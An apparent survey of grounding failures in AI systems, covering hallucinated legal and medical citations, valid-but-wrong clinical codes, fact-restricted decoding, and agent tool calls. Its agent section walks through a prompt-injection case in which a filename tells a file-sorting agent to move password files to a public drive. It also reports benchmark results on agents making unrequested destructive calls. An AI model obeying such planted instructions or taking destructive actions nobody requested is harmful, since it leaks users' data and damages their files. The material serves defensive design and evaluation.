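Rankings also differ between studies. *DeepResearch Bench* (2025) found Perplexity's agent more accurate in its citations than OpenAI's, the reverse of the order here, although it tested an earlier version of OpenAI's agent. Studies repeatedly find that far more citations have working links than support the text.

### Legal and medical answers

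Legal research services can control their sources better than a web search does because they can draw on their own databases of cases and statutes. LexisNexis, one of the two largest, has called its content a "closed universe". Some providers promised hallucination-free legal citations.

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested that promise with more than 200 preregistered legal questions and reviewed the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or wrongly asserted that a source supported something. Three tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated in 17 to 33 percent of cases, less often than GPT-4 did without a legal database. LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI accurately answered 65 percent of the questions, and Thomson Reuters's Westlaw tool 42 percent.

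These rates combine errors about the law with errors about what a source supports, so the rate of unsupported citations alone must be lower. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) also cautions that the study appears to have tested older versions of the products.

The Westlaw tool described a paragraph in the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure about whether certain deadlines limit a court's power. The rules are real, but they contain no such paragraph. A registry can only confirm the existence of what it lists, so one that lists whole documents can't catch an invented paragraph.

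In the other error, Lexis+ AI answered a question about abortion law with the "undue burden" standard from *Casey*, which the US Supreme Court overruled in *Dobbs* in 2022. *Casey* is a real case that did set out this standard. A citation to it could meet the criteria of existence, accurate details, support and reliance, and still mislead a lawyer about current law. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, treats whether a source is adequate for the reader's purpose as a separate question. In medicine, adequacy depends on factors such as a study's design, its age and the patients it covered.

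*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) evaluates models with SourceCheckup, a system that generates medical questions like those people ask online, splits each model's answer into single statements, and checks every statement against the sources provided. An earlier round, described by Stanford's AI institute, HAI, tested five leading models on 1,200 questions and more than 40,000 pairs of statements and sources. Most of the models struggled to produce relevant sources. *When fluency outpaces provenance* notes that valid links did not ensure full support even when a model retrieved sources before answering.

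### Real papers and relevant papers

Unlike these systems, a research system called GRAFT strictly limits the model to a fixed list of sources. Given a scientific paper, it finds related ones among 11,359 papers on language processing. da Silva, Yan and colleagues (2026) had a language model summarise each paper in about sixteen short statements on its problems, methods, results and contributions. The first twelve tokens of each statement identify the paper. A small model writes these identifiers, and a prefix tree blocks any other output, so every result is a real paper.

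Da Silva and colleagues counted two papers as related if their statements were similar or they shared citations. On average, a paper in the test had 39 related papers. When the system simply merged the model's lists, the first 20 results included 28.4 percent of the related papers, or about 11. The other nine or so were real papers that did not count as related.

The full system also uses the links to discard unrelated results, which raised the figure to about 32 percent. But the same links define the correct answers, so this improvement isn't independent evidence of relevance.

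A second test avoids the problem. It used 500 papers from outside the collection and counted a result as correct if the paper cited it. On average, each paper cited about four papers in the collection. The table shows how many of those cited papers each method included in its first 20 results.

| Method | Cited papers found |
|---|---|
| GRAFT | 54.8% |
| Search through the links between papers | 50.1% |
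| Keyword search (BM25) | 30.9% |
| Similarity of titles and abstracts (MiniLM) | 29.3% |
| Similarity of titles and abstracts (SPECTER2) | 22.5% |

All five methods can return only papers in the collection, so they all guarantee that the papers they return exist. But the best method is more than twice as good as the worst at finding the papers that authors chose to cite. Even GRAFT found only two or three cited papers per list of 20, although some of the others may have been relevant papers that the authors didn't know about or didn't need.

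A paper can also be related to a topic without supporting a particular claim about it. A paper that refutes the claim, for example, is usually on the same topic, so a search for related papers should return it.

### Checking a claim against its source

More precise citations could prevent some of these failures. If the Westlaw tool had used guaranteed pointers like those in Anthropic's citation feature, it could not have cited the missing paragraph. Pointers also let readers check a few sentences instead of a whole document. But a valid pointer does not guarantee that the passage supports the claim, and a short passage can leave out context that a reader needs. For example, a pointer to the "undue burden" passage in *Casey* would not show that a later case overruled the decision.

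#### Models as checkers

Developers can also have a second model test whether a passage entails a claim, meaning that the claim must be true if the passage is. Most of the studies above measured support this way, so the accuracy of these checkers affects both the tools and the studies' measurements.

The published figures aren't directly comparable. In the test of nine public systems, the judge's verdicts on 100 pairs correlated with human verdicts at 0.62, which Narayanan Venkit and colleagues call moderate agreement. Onweller and colleagues cite a benchmark called AttributionBench, on which even a model trained for the task reached an average F1 score of only 80 percent. For medical statements, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4 agreed with doctors 88 percent of the time.

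Suppose a checker is right 88 percent of the time for both supported and unsupported claims, and a tool produces 1,000 citations, of which 300 (a made-up figure) lack support. The checker flags 264 of those 300 and 84 of the 700 good ones. If the tool deletes everything flagged, the share of citations that lack support falls from 30 percent to 5.5 percent (36 of the remaining 652), but the 84 good citations are lost too. The gain would be smaller if the checker tended to misread the same passages as the model that wrote the answer.

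Errors of this size also distort the measurements. If a judge is wrong with probability e in both directions, and the true share of unsupported claims is u, the measured share m is

m = (1 − e)·u + e·(1 − u)

and so

u = (m − e) / (1 − 2e)

Onweller and colleagues measured 23.2 percent of claims as unsupported for Claude Opus 4.5 and 52.3 percent for GPT-5.4. If the judge were wrong 12 percent of the time, the true shares would be about 15 percent and 53 percent. The judge's real error rate may be different, but mistakes of this kind make the best tools look worse than they are and barely change the results for middling ones. The gap between the two models would still be wide.

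#### People as checkers

Human checking is much slower. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues needed about 80,000 judgements and considered human judges too expensive. People also disagree with one another. According to Stanford HAI, the model's answers in the medical study matched the doctors' consensus more often than the doctors agreed among themselves. A checker that matches doctors 88 percent of the time may therefore be about as good as a single doctor, and some of the remaining 12 percent may be cases without a clear answer.

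People may agree least about unsupported statements, which are the cases that matter most. To test GRAFT's summaries, three annotators rated how well 40 statements fitted the papers they came from. All three judged 35 of the 40 to be well grounded. One measure of agreement beyond chance gave 0.91 out of 1 and another gave 0.25. Da Silva and colleagues attribute the low value to the rarity of badly grounded statements, which is known to distort that measure. With so few of these statements, the test also provides little evidence on whether people can agree about which statements are unsupported.

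The three reviewers in the *Lancet* study sometimes disagreed even on the simpler question of whether a reference was invented. Their agreement was 0.71 on a similar scale.

### How faulty citations get past readers

Most readers of an AI answer, and many professionals, check far less than these annotators did. Three to five expert reviewers read each NeurIPS paper, yet the 100 invented citations appeared in 53 published papers. Zhao and colleagues tracked 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references through journal publication and found that 85.3 percent of the invented references remained. They also estimate that 78.8 percent of invented references submitted to arXiv get past its moderators, who don't systematically check reference lists.

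Ansari suggests that a working link discourages further checking, because a reviewer who clicks it sees a real paper and assumes that the citation is right. That may explain some cases. But Ansari classed 66 of the 100 citations as complete inventions, and a search for the title would have exposed most of those. It seems more likely that reviewers didn't look them up, perhaps because they trusted the authors or had no time.

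Onweller and colleagues expect the high rate of working, relevant links to give users a false sense of trust. Their study didn't include readers, so it can't measure this effect, and the figures from peer review don't separate trust in a citation from lack of time to check it. *When fluency outpaces provenance* points out that people with health questions may lack the time, medical knowledge or database access to check an answer, which is extra work after they already have the answer in a convenient form.

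A long source list can make an answer look more careful without adding evidence. YouChat's deep research mode listed 57 sources per answer on average but left 66 percent of them uncited.

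## Valid codes and facts that mean something else

A reader can see the title of a wrongly cited paper, but a diagnosis code shows almost nothing about what it means. In ICD-10-CM, I50.21 means acute systolic heart failure, in which the heart suddenly fails to pump strongly enough. Changing the first digit after the point gives I50.31, acute diastolic heart failure, in which the heart doesn't fill properly between beats. Changing the last digit of I50.21 gives I50.22, chronic systolic heart failure, a long-term condition. All three codes exist, so a lookup accepts any of them for any patient. *Beyond ICD Codes* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists them in a coding system built from the official descriptions.

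*From Memorization to Generalization* (2025) calls an identifier arbitrary if it doesn't resemble the term it stands for. In one vocabulary of symptoms, HP:0001337 means tremor and HP:0001251 means ataxia (poor coordination). Package names are usually more informative, so a developer may notice that `pillow` is an odd choice for reading a PDF. ICD-10-CM codes aren't completely arbitrary, because the first characters place a condition in a chapter and a category. But this can make an error harder to spot, since a code with the wrong last digit often describes something similar.

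Hospitals use clinical codes to justify payment, and researchers use them to track disease, so small differences between them matter. *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models* (2025) describes a model that assigned M25.561, pain in the right knee, to a case of pain in the left knee. In another case, a model misread an ordinary haemoglobin result as haemoglobin A1c, a test used for diabetes, and added a diabetes code.

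### How many wrong codes a lookup would accept

An existence check catches few errors if most wrong codes are valid. In *Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders*, Soroush, Glicksberg and colleagues (2024) measured how often wrong codes were valid by giving models from 2023 the description of a code and asking for the code. The table shows the results for GPT-4, the best model, on two generations of diagnosis codes and on CPT, the American codes for medical procedures.

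| Code system | Correct | Valid but wrong | Invented | Wrong codes that a lookup would accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICD-9-CM | 46% | 52% | 2% | 97% |
| CPT | 50% | 47% | 3% | 94% |
| ICD-10-CM | 34% | 54% | 12% | 82% |

Some of the wrong codes were close to correct. Two doctors compared the descriptions of the predicted and correct codes in a sample that favoured common codes. In the 46 cases where GPT-4 missed the exact ICD-10-CM code, they judged 11 percent of its answers equivalent to the right code and another 13 percent correct but too general. The choice of list also matters. About 13 percent of GPT-4's wrong ICD-10-CM codes were real categories too vague for billing, so a list of billable codes would have rejected them too.

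Valid codes can be rare among all possible strings and still be common among a model's mistakes. Customs authorities classify goods with six-digit Harmonized System codes. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) note in *Trie Constraints and Hierarchy-Aware Semantic Alignment for HS Code Prediction* that a wrong code can lead to excessive duties or regulatory violations. Only 5,612 of the million possible six-digit strings are valid, so a lookup would reject nearly every random string. Models' mistakes tend to be closer to the right code. More than 85 percent of GPT-4's wrong ICD-10-CM diagnosis codes, for example, matched the right code for at least three characters, and valid codes are much denser among strings that share those characters.

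Each identifier in SNOMED CT, a vocabulary of more than 350,000 clinical concepts, ends with a check digit. Software calculates this digit from the others, so changing any single digit makes the identifier invalid. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026) found that a wrong check digit accounted for nearly all the malformed identifiers that three recent models produced. But a check digit can't help when a model writes the correct identifier of the wrong concept, and in the same study the models did this at least twice as often as they invented an identifier.

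### Writing, searching for and masking codes

Born and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on hospital discharge summaries. In one test, the researchers marked the relevant phrases and the models wrote a SNOMED CT code for each from memory. In another, the models picked out the phrases themselves, a search returned the five concepts with the most similar names, and the models chose one.

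In *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding* (2026), Yock, Cao and colleagues gave six models tools for searching the official ICD-10-CM reference material. The models had to find all the codes for a discharge summary, and the software rejected any code that no earlier search had returned.

Two other studies used masks. Cheng and colleagues trained four small models to write codes as Semantic IDs, like those YouTube uses for videos, so that related diagnoses share their first tokens. In *Explainable ICD Coding via Entity Linking* (2025), Barreiros, Coutinho and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter medical model write the official title of a code for each marked phrase. A prefix tree allowed only real titles, each of which corresponds to a code.

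The table shows what share of the codes in each test were invalid, valid but wrong, or an exact match. For tests that cover several models or datasets, the table gives the range.

| Study | Method | Invalid | Valid but wrong | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soroush and colleagues, ICD-10-CM | From memory | 12% | 54% | 34% |
| Born and colleagues | From memory | 14–19% | 41–56% | 30–45% |
| Born and colleagues | Search, then choice | Almost 0% | 80–84% | 16–20% |
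| Yock and colleagues | Search, then choice | 0% | 44–64% | 36–56% |
| Cheng and colleagues, ICD-10-CM | Mask, trained models | 0% | 39–42% | 58–61% |
| Barreiros and colleagues | Mask, prompt with examples | 0% | 90–94% | 6–10% |
| Barreiros and colleagues | Mask, trained models | 0% | 33–43% | 57–67% |

The rows can't be used to rank the methods, because the tasks differ. Writing the code that matches a given description is much easier than finding every code for a hospital stay. Search and masks removed nearly all the invalid codes, but at least a third of the remaining codes in each of these tests were still wrong. *Hybrid-Code v2* (2025) describes another coding system with the same limit, whose design rules out invented codes but only reduces the number of wrong ones.

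In the study by Barreiros and colleagues, a mask limited the prompted and trained models to real titles, but training made far more difference than the mask. *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?* (2026) likewise found that the main improvement came from training on worked examples. But training doesn't help equally with all codes. One of Cheng and colleagues' models had an F1 score of 63.2 on codes that appeared more than 500 times in its training data, but only 4.2 on those that appeared ten times or fewer.

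#### Reading the search results

The 16 to 20 percent for search in the study by Born and colleagues probably doesn't measure the same thing as the 68 to 72 percent precision reported when the models picked out phrases and wrote the codes from memory. By the measure used for the memory results, GPT-5.2 recovered 45 percent of the annotations, yet it got only 30 percent of the codes right when the phrases were already marked. The higher figures may therefore count a phrase as found whatever code the model gave it. On another measure, which compares the text assigned to each concept, search improved the scores of all three models, from 5–9 percent to 12–15 percent.

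The reference answers are also a problem, because Born and colleagues revised them using medical coding software that their employer sells. They acknowledge that this favours their own system, so the other models' reported accuracy may be too low. The bias doesn't affect the count of invalid codes.

That count also misses some outdated codes. SNOMED CT keeps retired concepts in its files and marks them inactive, so a check that only looks for the number accepts them. Without search, about 4 to 5 percent of the distinct codes the models wrote were inactive. GPT-5.2 also sometimes gave codes from LOINC, a separate vocabulary for tests and measurements. For MCV, the average volume of a red blood cell, one of its answers was a real LOINC code for the largest dimension of a tumour.

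Having a model choose from search results worked much better on a simpler task. *Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors* (de Almeida, de Camargo and colleagues, 2025) tested 33 models on 437 short clinical expressions in Portuguese, giving them search results from a primary-care classification of about 1,300 categories. Most models returned valid codes, and the best had an F1 score of 0.87. But always taking the first search result scored 0.80, so the best model added only 0.07.

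### Restricting a model to true facts

The same problem arises when the registry contains whole statements. *ReFactX* (2025), by Pozzi, Palmonari and colleagues, describes a system that lets a model look up facts by writing them under a mask. The system turned more than 800 million Wikidata statements into short lines, such as `<Slumdog Millionaire> <director> <Danny Boyle>`, and stored them in a 95-gigabyte prefix tree on disk.

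The model reasons in ordinary text until it writes a command to fetch a fact. The mask then permits only text that leads to a line in the tree, and switches off when the line is complete. In the paper's example, a model without the mask wrote the false fact `<Danny Boyle> <born> <1960-09-15>`. With the mask, it couldn't write `born` because no line about Boyle has that relation. It wrote `date of birth` instead, and the tree then allowed only the correct date, 1956-10-20.

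Pozzi and colleagues tested the system on 200 questions from each of three public collections and on 278 questions about a central bank's private financial data. For the bank questions, they built a separate tree from the bank's records. The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B, calculated from the published accuracy and precision. "No answer" includes cases where the model said it didn't know or ran out of space.

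| Questions | Method | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Model alone | 56.5% | 35.5% | 8.0% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | ReFactX | 81.0% | 5.5% | 13.5% |
| Mintaka | Model alone | 82.0% | 16.0% | 2.0% |
| Mintaka | ReFactX | 56.0% | 5.0% | 39.0% |
| WebQSP | Model alone | 80.5% | 17.5% | 2.0% |
| WebQSP | ReFactX | 63.5% | 11.0% | 25.5% |
| Bank | Model alone | 18.3% | 61.2% | 20.5% |
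| Bank | ReFactX | 42.8% | 42.8% | 14.4% |

ReFactX reduced wrong answers on all four sets, but on Mintaka and WebQSP it also lost many right ones, mostly because the model gave no answer to questions it could have answered from memory. As with package names, whether this is a good trade depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The same Llama model judged which answers were right, so the exact percentages should be read with some caution. The mask added only 1.3 percent to the generation time in a test with a smaller model.

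The bank's questions are the clearest example of a model giving wrong answers despite using true facts. Every fact the model fetched came from the bank's records, but half of the answers it gave were wrong.

#### How a true fact leads to a wrong answer

Counting is one cause. To say how many films Danny Boyle directed, the model has to fetch a fact for each film and detect when it has them all. If it stops after five, every fact is true but the answer "five" is wrong. Finding the facts is also harder because they start with the film, so a model that has only the director's name can't use a line that starts with `Slumdog Millionaire` to find that film. The two largest models answered less than 10 percent of the bank's counting questions correctly.

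Other questions depend on how things are ordered, which a single fact doesn't show. Pozzi and colleagues mention a question about the birthplace of the 16th president of the United States. The tree can guarantee a real birthplace for whichever president the model names, but it can't help the model identify the sixteenth. On Mintaka questions about the largest, oldest or most of something, Llama 3.3 70B was right only 14.3 percent of the time.

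A fact can also lack the context needed for a conclusion. The Wikidata version that Pozzi and colleagues used leaves out qualifiers, the details attached to a statement, such as when it started and stopped being true. A statement that a footballer is a member of a club might therefore refer to a contract that ended years ago. It would support the claim that the footballer once played there, but not that they still do.

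### Describing the condition before choosing a code

Models are much better at ordinary language than at code numbers, so a developer can ask the model for a description first and have software find the matching code. *Challenges and Solutions in Applying Large Language Models to Guideline-Based Management Planning* describes a method in which a model lists the conditions and treatments in a record and a search matches each to a code.

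*Developing an ICD-10 Coding Assistant* tested, on a small sample of 25 documents, whether rewording a record's text helps software find the right code. Searches using the original wording failed for 42.1 percent of diagnoses and 76.4 percent of procedures. When GPT-4 first rewrote the text to resemble an official description, the failure rates fell modestly, to 37.1 and 71.7 percent.

Cheng and colleagues designed Semantic IDs to reflect meaning, so related diagnoses share tokens. When they reassigned the IDs at random, the F1 score fell from 56.4 to 53.7.

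Neither change removes the need to understand the record. *Enhancing medical coding efficiency through domain-specific fine-tuned large language models* reports training models on 74,260 pairs of codes and official descriptions, which raised exact matches from under 1 percent to 97 percent. After more training on varied wording, the models found the exact code for 69.2 percent of real clinical notes and the right category for 87.2 percent. A model can apparently know nearly every code and still choose the wrong one for a patient.

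### Showing the official label

Software can also return the official label after the model chooses a code. If the model outputs I50.31 for a patient with systolic failure, the software returns "acute diastolic heart failure", and the model can then detect the mistake.

The agents in the study by Yock and colleagues could also read a code's full official entry, including the rules for using it. They had read the entry for 74 to 95 percent of the wrong codes they submitted. Yock and colleagues conclude that reading the entries did nothing to filter out wrong codes. The agents had the codes' definitions but misjudged whether the codes applied.

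But that figure excludes any errors that the entry helped an agent avoid. The label may well help agents catch slips in the code itself. For at most 3 percent of the injury-related codes they missed, the agents found the right base code but got the final character wrong. To measure the benefit, researchers would have to remove only the official entry, but Yock and colleagues removed all the tools together.

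A label might help a human user more, because the user may know the patient and can't be expected to remember the codes. None of these coding studies measured whether it does.

### Narrowing the list to the patient or question

A shorter list of allowed values leaves fewer possible errors. dottxt proposes restricting a drug-allergy field to substances relevant to one patient, but gives no accuracy measurements for this. None of these coding studies tested a filter based on a patient's age, sex or affected side. A rule about sides could have blocked the right-knee code in the earlier example, but only if the software had correctly read "left" in the record.

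The evidence comes mainly from search, which also narrows the list but may leave out the right code. Depending on the type of code, 66 to 86 percent of the injury-related codes that the agents missed had never appeared in any search result. Many of these described how or where an accident happened. Coding rules require such codes, but a doctor's note may contain nothing that prompts a search for them. Longer lists can help. When de Almeida and colleagues increased the number of results from 10 to 100, the best model's F1 score rose from 0.856 to 0.874.

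For facts, narrowing the list may help much more. Pozzi and colleagues compare ReFactX, which has 800 million facts, with Decoding on Graphs, which gives the model at most 120 facts connected to the people and things in the question. With a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, Decoding on Graphs reached 92.7 percent accuracy on WebQSP and ReFactX reached 55.5 percent. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the figures were 84.2 and 73.0 percent. The studies used different samples and scoring rules, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

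Developers also have to decide what happens when the search finds nothing suitable. *Extracting Medical Information From Unstructured Clinical Text Using Large Language Models* describes a system that offers the model the ten closest codes, but keeps the model's original code if the best match isn't close enough. This avoids forcing a bad choice, but it means the code is no longer guaranteed to be valid when there is no close match.

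### Human review

Human coders also make mistakes, and *Enhancing medical coding efficiency* puts their error rate at up to 20 percent. The reference answers in these studies come partly from human coders, and Yock and colleagues point out that some of these answers include codes for conditions that the clinical note doesn't mention. A model that leaves out such a code loses marks for an answer that may be right.

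*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* summarises a study in which reviewers preferred the codes that GPT-4 with search gave emergency patients to those assigned by the patients' own providers. This result is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many errors a reviewer would catch in either set of codes.

A second check by a model uses fewer resources, but it can replace one wrong code with another. In *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models*, a model coded an abnormal blood test as an abnormal lead level. The verification step changed this to a finding of an unspecified substance not normally in blood, which was closer to the right code but still wrong.

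Barreiros and colleagues argue that a coder needs to see the passage that justifies each code. Their system links each code to a passage, so a reviewer could compare a few words of the record with the code's official title instead of rereading the whole document. But the system doesn't find the passages. The tests used passages that were already marked, and a hospital would need a separate step to find them. Barreiros and colleagues measured how often the system chose the right code, but not whether the passages helped coders catch wrong codes.

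## Permitted agent actions that are wrong or harmful

An agent's tool call can move money, delete a file or send a message before anyone has looked at it, and some of those effects are permanent. A wrong diagnosis code, by contrast, stays in a record, where a reviewer may still find it.

An agent's *action space* is the set of calls it can make. It depends on which tools the agent has and which arguments each tool accepts. Arguments are the values the agent fills in, such as a recipient or an amount. A heating tool whose only argument is a whole number of degrees from 15 to 25 adds eleven actions. An email tool with a free-text body adds more than anyone could list, so a registry of tool names describes only part of an action space.

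### Four properties of a call

A good call has four properties:

- *It fits the schema*: it has the required arguments, each in the right format.
- *Its target exists*: the account, file or person it refers to is real.
- *The agent is authorised to make it*: someone entitled to decide has allowed this agent to do this.
- *It serves the user's purpose*: it does what the user wanted done.

Suppose a tenant who moved in September asks an agent to pay October's rent of 640 dollars. The tenant's saved payees still include the previous landlord, and the agent picks that account. The payment request has the right format, the account is open, and the tenant has allowed the agent to pay any saved payee up to 1,000 dollars, so the bank sends the money to the wrong person.

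The table compares this payment with three other faulty ones.

| Payment | First property it lacks | What can detect the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Amount written in words | Fits the schema | A format check before the call |
| Account number that no bank has issued | Target exists | The bank's own lookup |
| 6,400 dollars instead of 640 | Authorised | The spending limit |
| 640 dollars to the previous landlord | Serves the purpose | The tenant, or a record of the new tenancy |

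Some banks also compare the name a payer enters with the name on the account, much as a citation checker compares titles. That would catch a mistyped account number but not this mistake, because the agent would enter the previous landlord's name and account number, which would match.

A stricter permission that let the agent pay only the new landlord, and only 640 dollars a month, would make this mistake impossible. The authorisation check can include any part of a purpose that someone can write down as a rule. But the tenant would have to write the rule and remember to update it after every move or rent increase.

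### What a fixed list of actions prevents

If an agent can act only through tools, a fixed list of tools limits everything it can do. An agent that can only read a calendar and save draft emails can't delete a file or send anything, even if a user, a web page or the model's own mistake leads it to try. It can do only as much harm as its tools can do with the arguments they accept.

That limit weakens as the arguments become freer. A developer can restrict an email's recipient to five colleagues with an enum, but the body has to be free text to be of much use. The agent could still tell one colleague another's salary or ask for approval of a fraudulent invoice. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes the same weakness in a setup that controls which network services an agent can use. If email is allowed, a manipulated agent can send out sensitive data in a plausible message.

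A shell, the program that runs typed commands on a computer, removes most of the limit that a registry sets. It is one tool with one text argument, so almost any text fits its schema, and it can do anything the user's account can do. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) considers giving a shell to an assistant that organises files. The assistant could in principle do every task a user might want, but it might also delete many files by accident, and a malicious file could make it run an attacker's code. Allowing only certain commands may not be enough. The search command `find`, for example, has an option that runs another program on each file it finds, so software has to check the options as well. An allowed install command can also fetch a malicious package.

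#### Harm from a combination of permitted actions

Each action can be harmless on its own and harmful in a sequence. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an agent that may use only `find` and `mv`, which moves files. An attack could go like this:

1. The user asks the agent to move all tax-related PDF files into a folder called Taxes.
2. The agent runs `find`. One of the results is a file from an attacker, whose long name includes an instruction to gather password files for a backup.
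3. The agent runs `find` again, this time for files with "password" in their names.
4. The agent runs `mv` to put those files on a public network drive.

A check on the command names accepts all three commands. A check on the arguments could stop the last one by allowing `mv` to move files only into the Taxes folder, which works because this task has one known destination. An agent that sometimes has a good reason to use the public drive needs a rule about where the files came from, and software can apply that rule only if it tracks each file's origin from one call to the next.

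### Action masks in games and robots

Developers restricted programs to valid actions long before language models called tools. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. *Invalid-action masking* changes the logits in the same way as constrained decoding, giving a probability of zero to every action that the rules forbid in the current situation. DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) masked illegal moves in chess and Go, so all its moves were legal from the first training game, when it was still playing almost at random.

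*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) compared masking invalid actions with penalizing them in a simple strategy game. As the map grew, programs that only received penalties had increasing trouble learning to play, while those with a mask continued to learn. The mask kept them from trying huge numbers of useless actions, but they still had to learn from the rewards which valid actions were good.

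*Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) brought language models into this approach with SayCan, a system for a kitchen robot with 551 skills, such as picking up a sponge. For each skill, the language model estimated how likely its description was as the next step, and a second model, trained on the robot's experience, estimated the chance that the skill would succeed in the current situation. The robot chose the skill with the highest product:

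score = p(description | request and earlier steps) × p(success | current situation)

Suppose a user has spilled a drink and no sponge is in reach. If "pick up the sponge" gets 0.5 from the language model but has only a 0.1 chance of success, its score is 0.05. If "find a sponge" gets 0.3 and has a 0.9 chance, its score is 0.27, so the robot looks for a sponge first. (These figures are made up.)

On 101 requests in a mock kitchen, SayCan made a suitable plan 84 percent of the time and carried it out 74 percent of the time. Without its estimates of whether each action would succeed, it made a suitable plan 67 percent of the time. The estimates indicate whether an action can work now, which a fixed list does not. Even with them, about one plan in six was unsuitable, although every step was a listed skill.

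### How benchmarks detect wrong calls

*ToolScan* (2024) sorts the errors of tool-using models into types, including invalid formats, nonexistent function names, wrong argument names, types and values, and missing or repeated calls. A mask built from the tools' schemas can prevent errors in format, names and types, but not wrong values or missing calls. Most models invented more function names when a request contained extra requirements that the available tools couldn't meet, which suggests that models sometimes invent a tool to do something the listed tools can't.

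Irrelevant tools on the list can also cause errors. *Towards Reliable Benchmarking* (2025) added functions that a task didn't need. Accuracy fell sharply for all models when the extra functions shared variables with the needed ones. Unconnected extra functions had mixed effects, and GPT-5 did better with them. Removing unneeded tools can therefore improve accuracy as well as limit harm, especially when those tools resemble the right ones.

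#### Scoring the final state

A benchmark can also check the results of an agent's calls instead of their form. In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), an agent handles customer service for a simulated shop or airline. A second language model plays the customer, and the agent has a written policy to follow and tools that read and change a database. At the end, software compares the database with the state it should be in. This kind of comparison would catch the misdirected rent, because the money would be in the wrong account. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, succeeded on fewer than half of the tasks. Given eight attempts at each shop task, it succeeded every time on fewer than a quarter of them.

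Judging an agent by the final state it leaves requires someone to work out the correct state in advance, which is possible in a simulation but rarely in real use. It can also miss harm the agent does along the way. *CAREFUL-Bench* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) examined this problem in the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard benchmark whose longer tasks use simulated services such as a file system, a trading account and a travel agency. For example, an agent that deletes a file and recreates it scores the same as one that leaves it alone.

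Kovalenko and Redchych ran each of the benchmark's 128 functions in the simulator to see what each one changed. Two people and two language models then judged which functions were destructive, meaning their effects can't be undone or reach another person. Under the new scoring rules, a conversation fails if the agent makes a destructive call that isn't in the reference solution or unnecessarily repeats certain changes. The table gives results for the 200 basic conversations.

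| Model | Passes the original check | Also passes the new rules | Unrequested destructive calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-xLAM-2-8B | 77.0% | 62.5% | 48 |
| xLAM-2-3B | 72.5% | 68.5% | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 71.5% | 69.0% | 17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 58.0% | 54.5% | 24 |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.0% | 46.5% | 30 |

Llama-xLAM-2-8B, a small model trained for tool use, leads by the original measure, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads when unrequested destructive calls count against a model. All of these calls used functions on the list. A function was considered destructive if any of the four judges classed it that way, and the counts depend heavily on this definition. Over all 800 conversations, Claude Haiku 5.5 made 201 unrequested destructive calls by this definition, but only 70 by the strictest judge's classification. The ranking of the models hardly changed with the definition.

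The Model Context Protocol lets developers label a tool as read-only or destructive, so Kovalenko and Redchych added these labels to the function descriptions. The labels did not measurably change the accuracy of any of the eight models tested. Unrequested destructive calls fell slightly for three models and rose for the other five. The prompt contained no instruction to use the labels, and adding one might have changed the result. Software that blocks destructive calls until a user approves them doesn't depend on the model using the labels.

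In the original benchmark, the scripted user never answers questions, so an agent that asks before deleting something fails that turn. When Kovalenko and Redchych added a user who answers, Claude Haiku 5.5's average score rose by 4.4 points, mainly because it could ask for clarification. But models almost never asked for permission. Of the 712 conversations that required a destructive call, no model completed more than 6 with every such call confirmed. The users had asked for these actions and supplied the details, so skipping confirmation isn't necessarily a fault. Still, a developer who wants confirmation probably has to enforce it outside the model.

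### Whether agents decline when no tool fits

An agent needs to recognise when none of its tools can do the task, just as a model restricted to package names needs the option to abstain. One part of the Berkeley benchmark tests this by offering models only irrelevant functions. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports that leading models correctly avoided calling one 80.2 percent of the time on average, while error rates for open models reached 37.5 percent.

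A model's skill at choosing a tool is a poor guide to whether it will decline when no tool applies. In tests for *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B made the correct tool call about equally often (54.5 and 55.5 percent). When no function applied, Llama declined 79.0 percent of the time and Mistral only 46.0 percent. The scoring software couldn't read another model's tool calls and counted them as refusals, which gave that model a misleading refusal rate of 97.5 percent.

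*Hammer* (2024) found that as small models learned to choose functions more accurately, they became worse at noticing when none of them fitted. The remedy was to add 7,500 training examples in which the right function was missing and the correct answer was an empty list. These examples teach a model to make no call, which is different from asking the user for help. Hammer2.1-7B, a later model in the series, asked no questions in the 800 conversations that Kovalenko and Redchych scored. In 200 conversations where the request lacked necessary information, it made 152 unrequested destructive calls.

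The usual tests may also be too easy. In most of them, the irrelevant tool takes quite different arguments from those in the request, so a model can decline because the arguments don't match, without understanding that the tool serves another purpose. By contrast, in an example from *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?* (2026), a user asks about PlayStation games and the only tool looks up Nintendo Switch games. The model should decline, although the request could presumably fill in the tool's arguments.

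#### Paired tasks

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 leading models on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should act on one task and refuse or ask for clarification on the other. The two tasks differ by a single change, such as a missing tool or a contradiction between two records. A model scores only if it handles both tasks correctly, so a model that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

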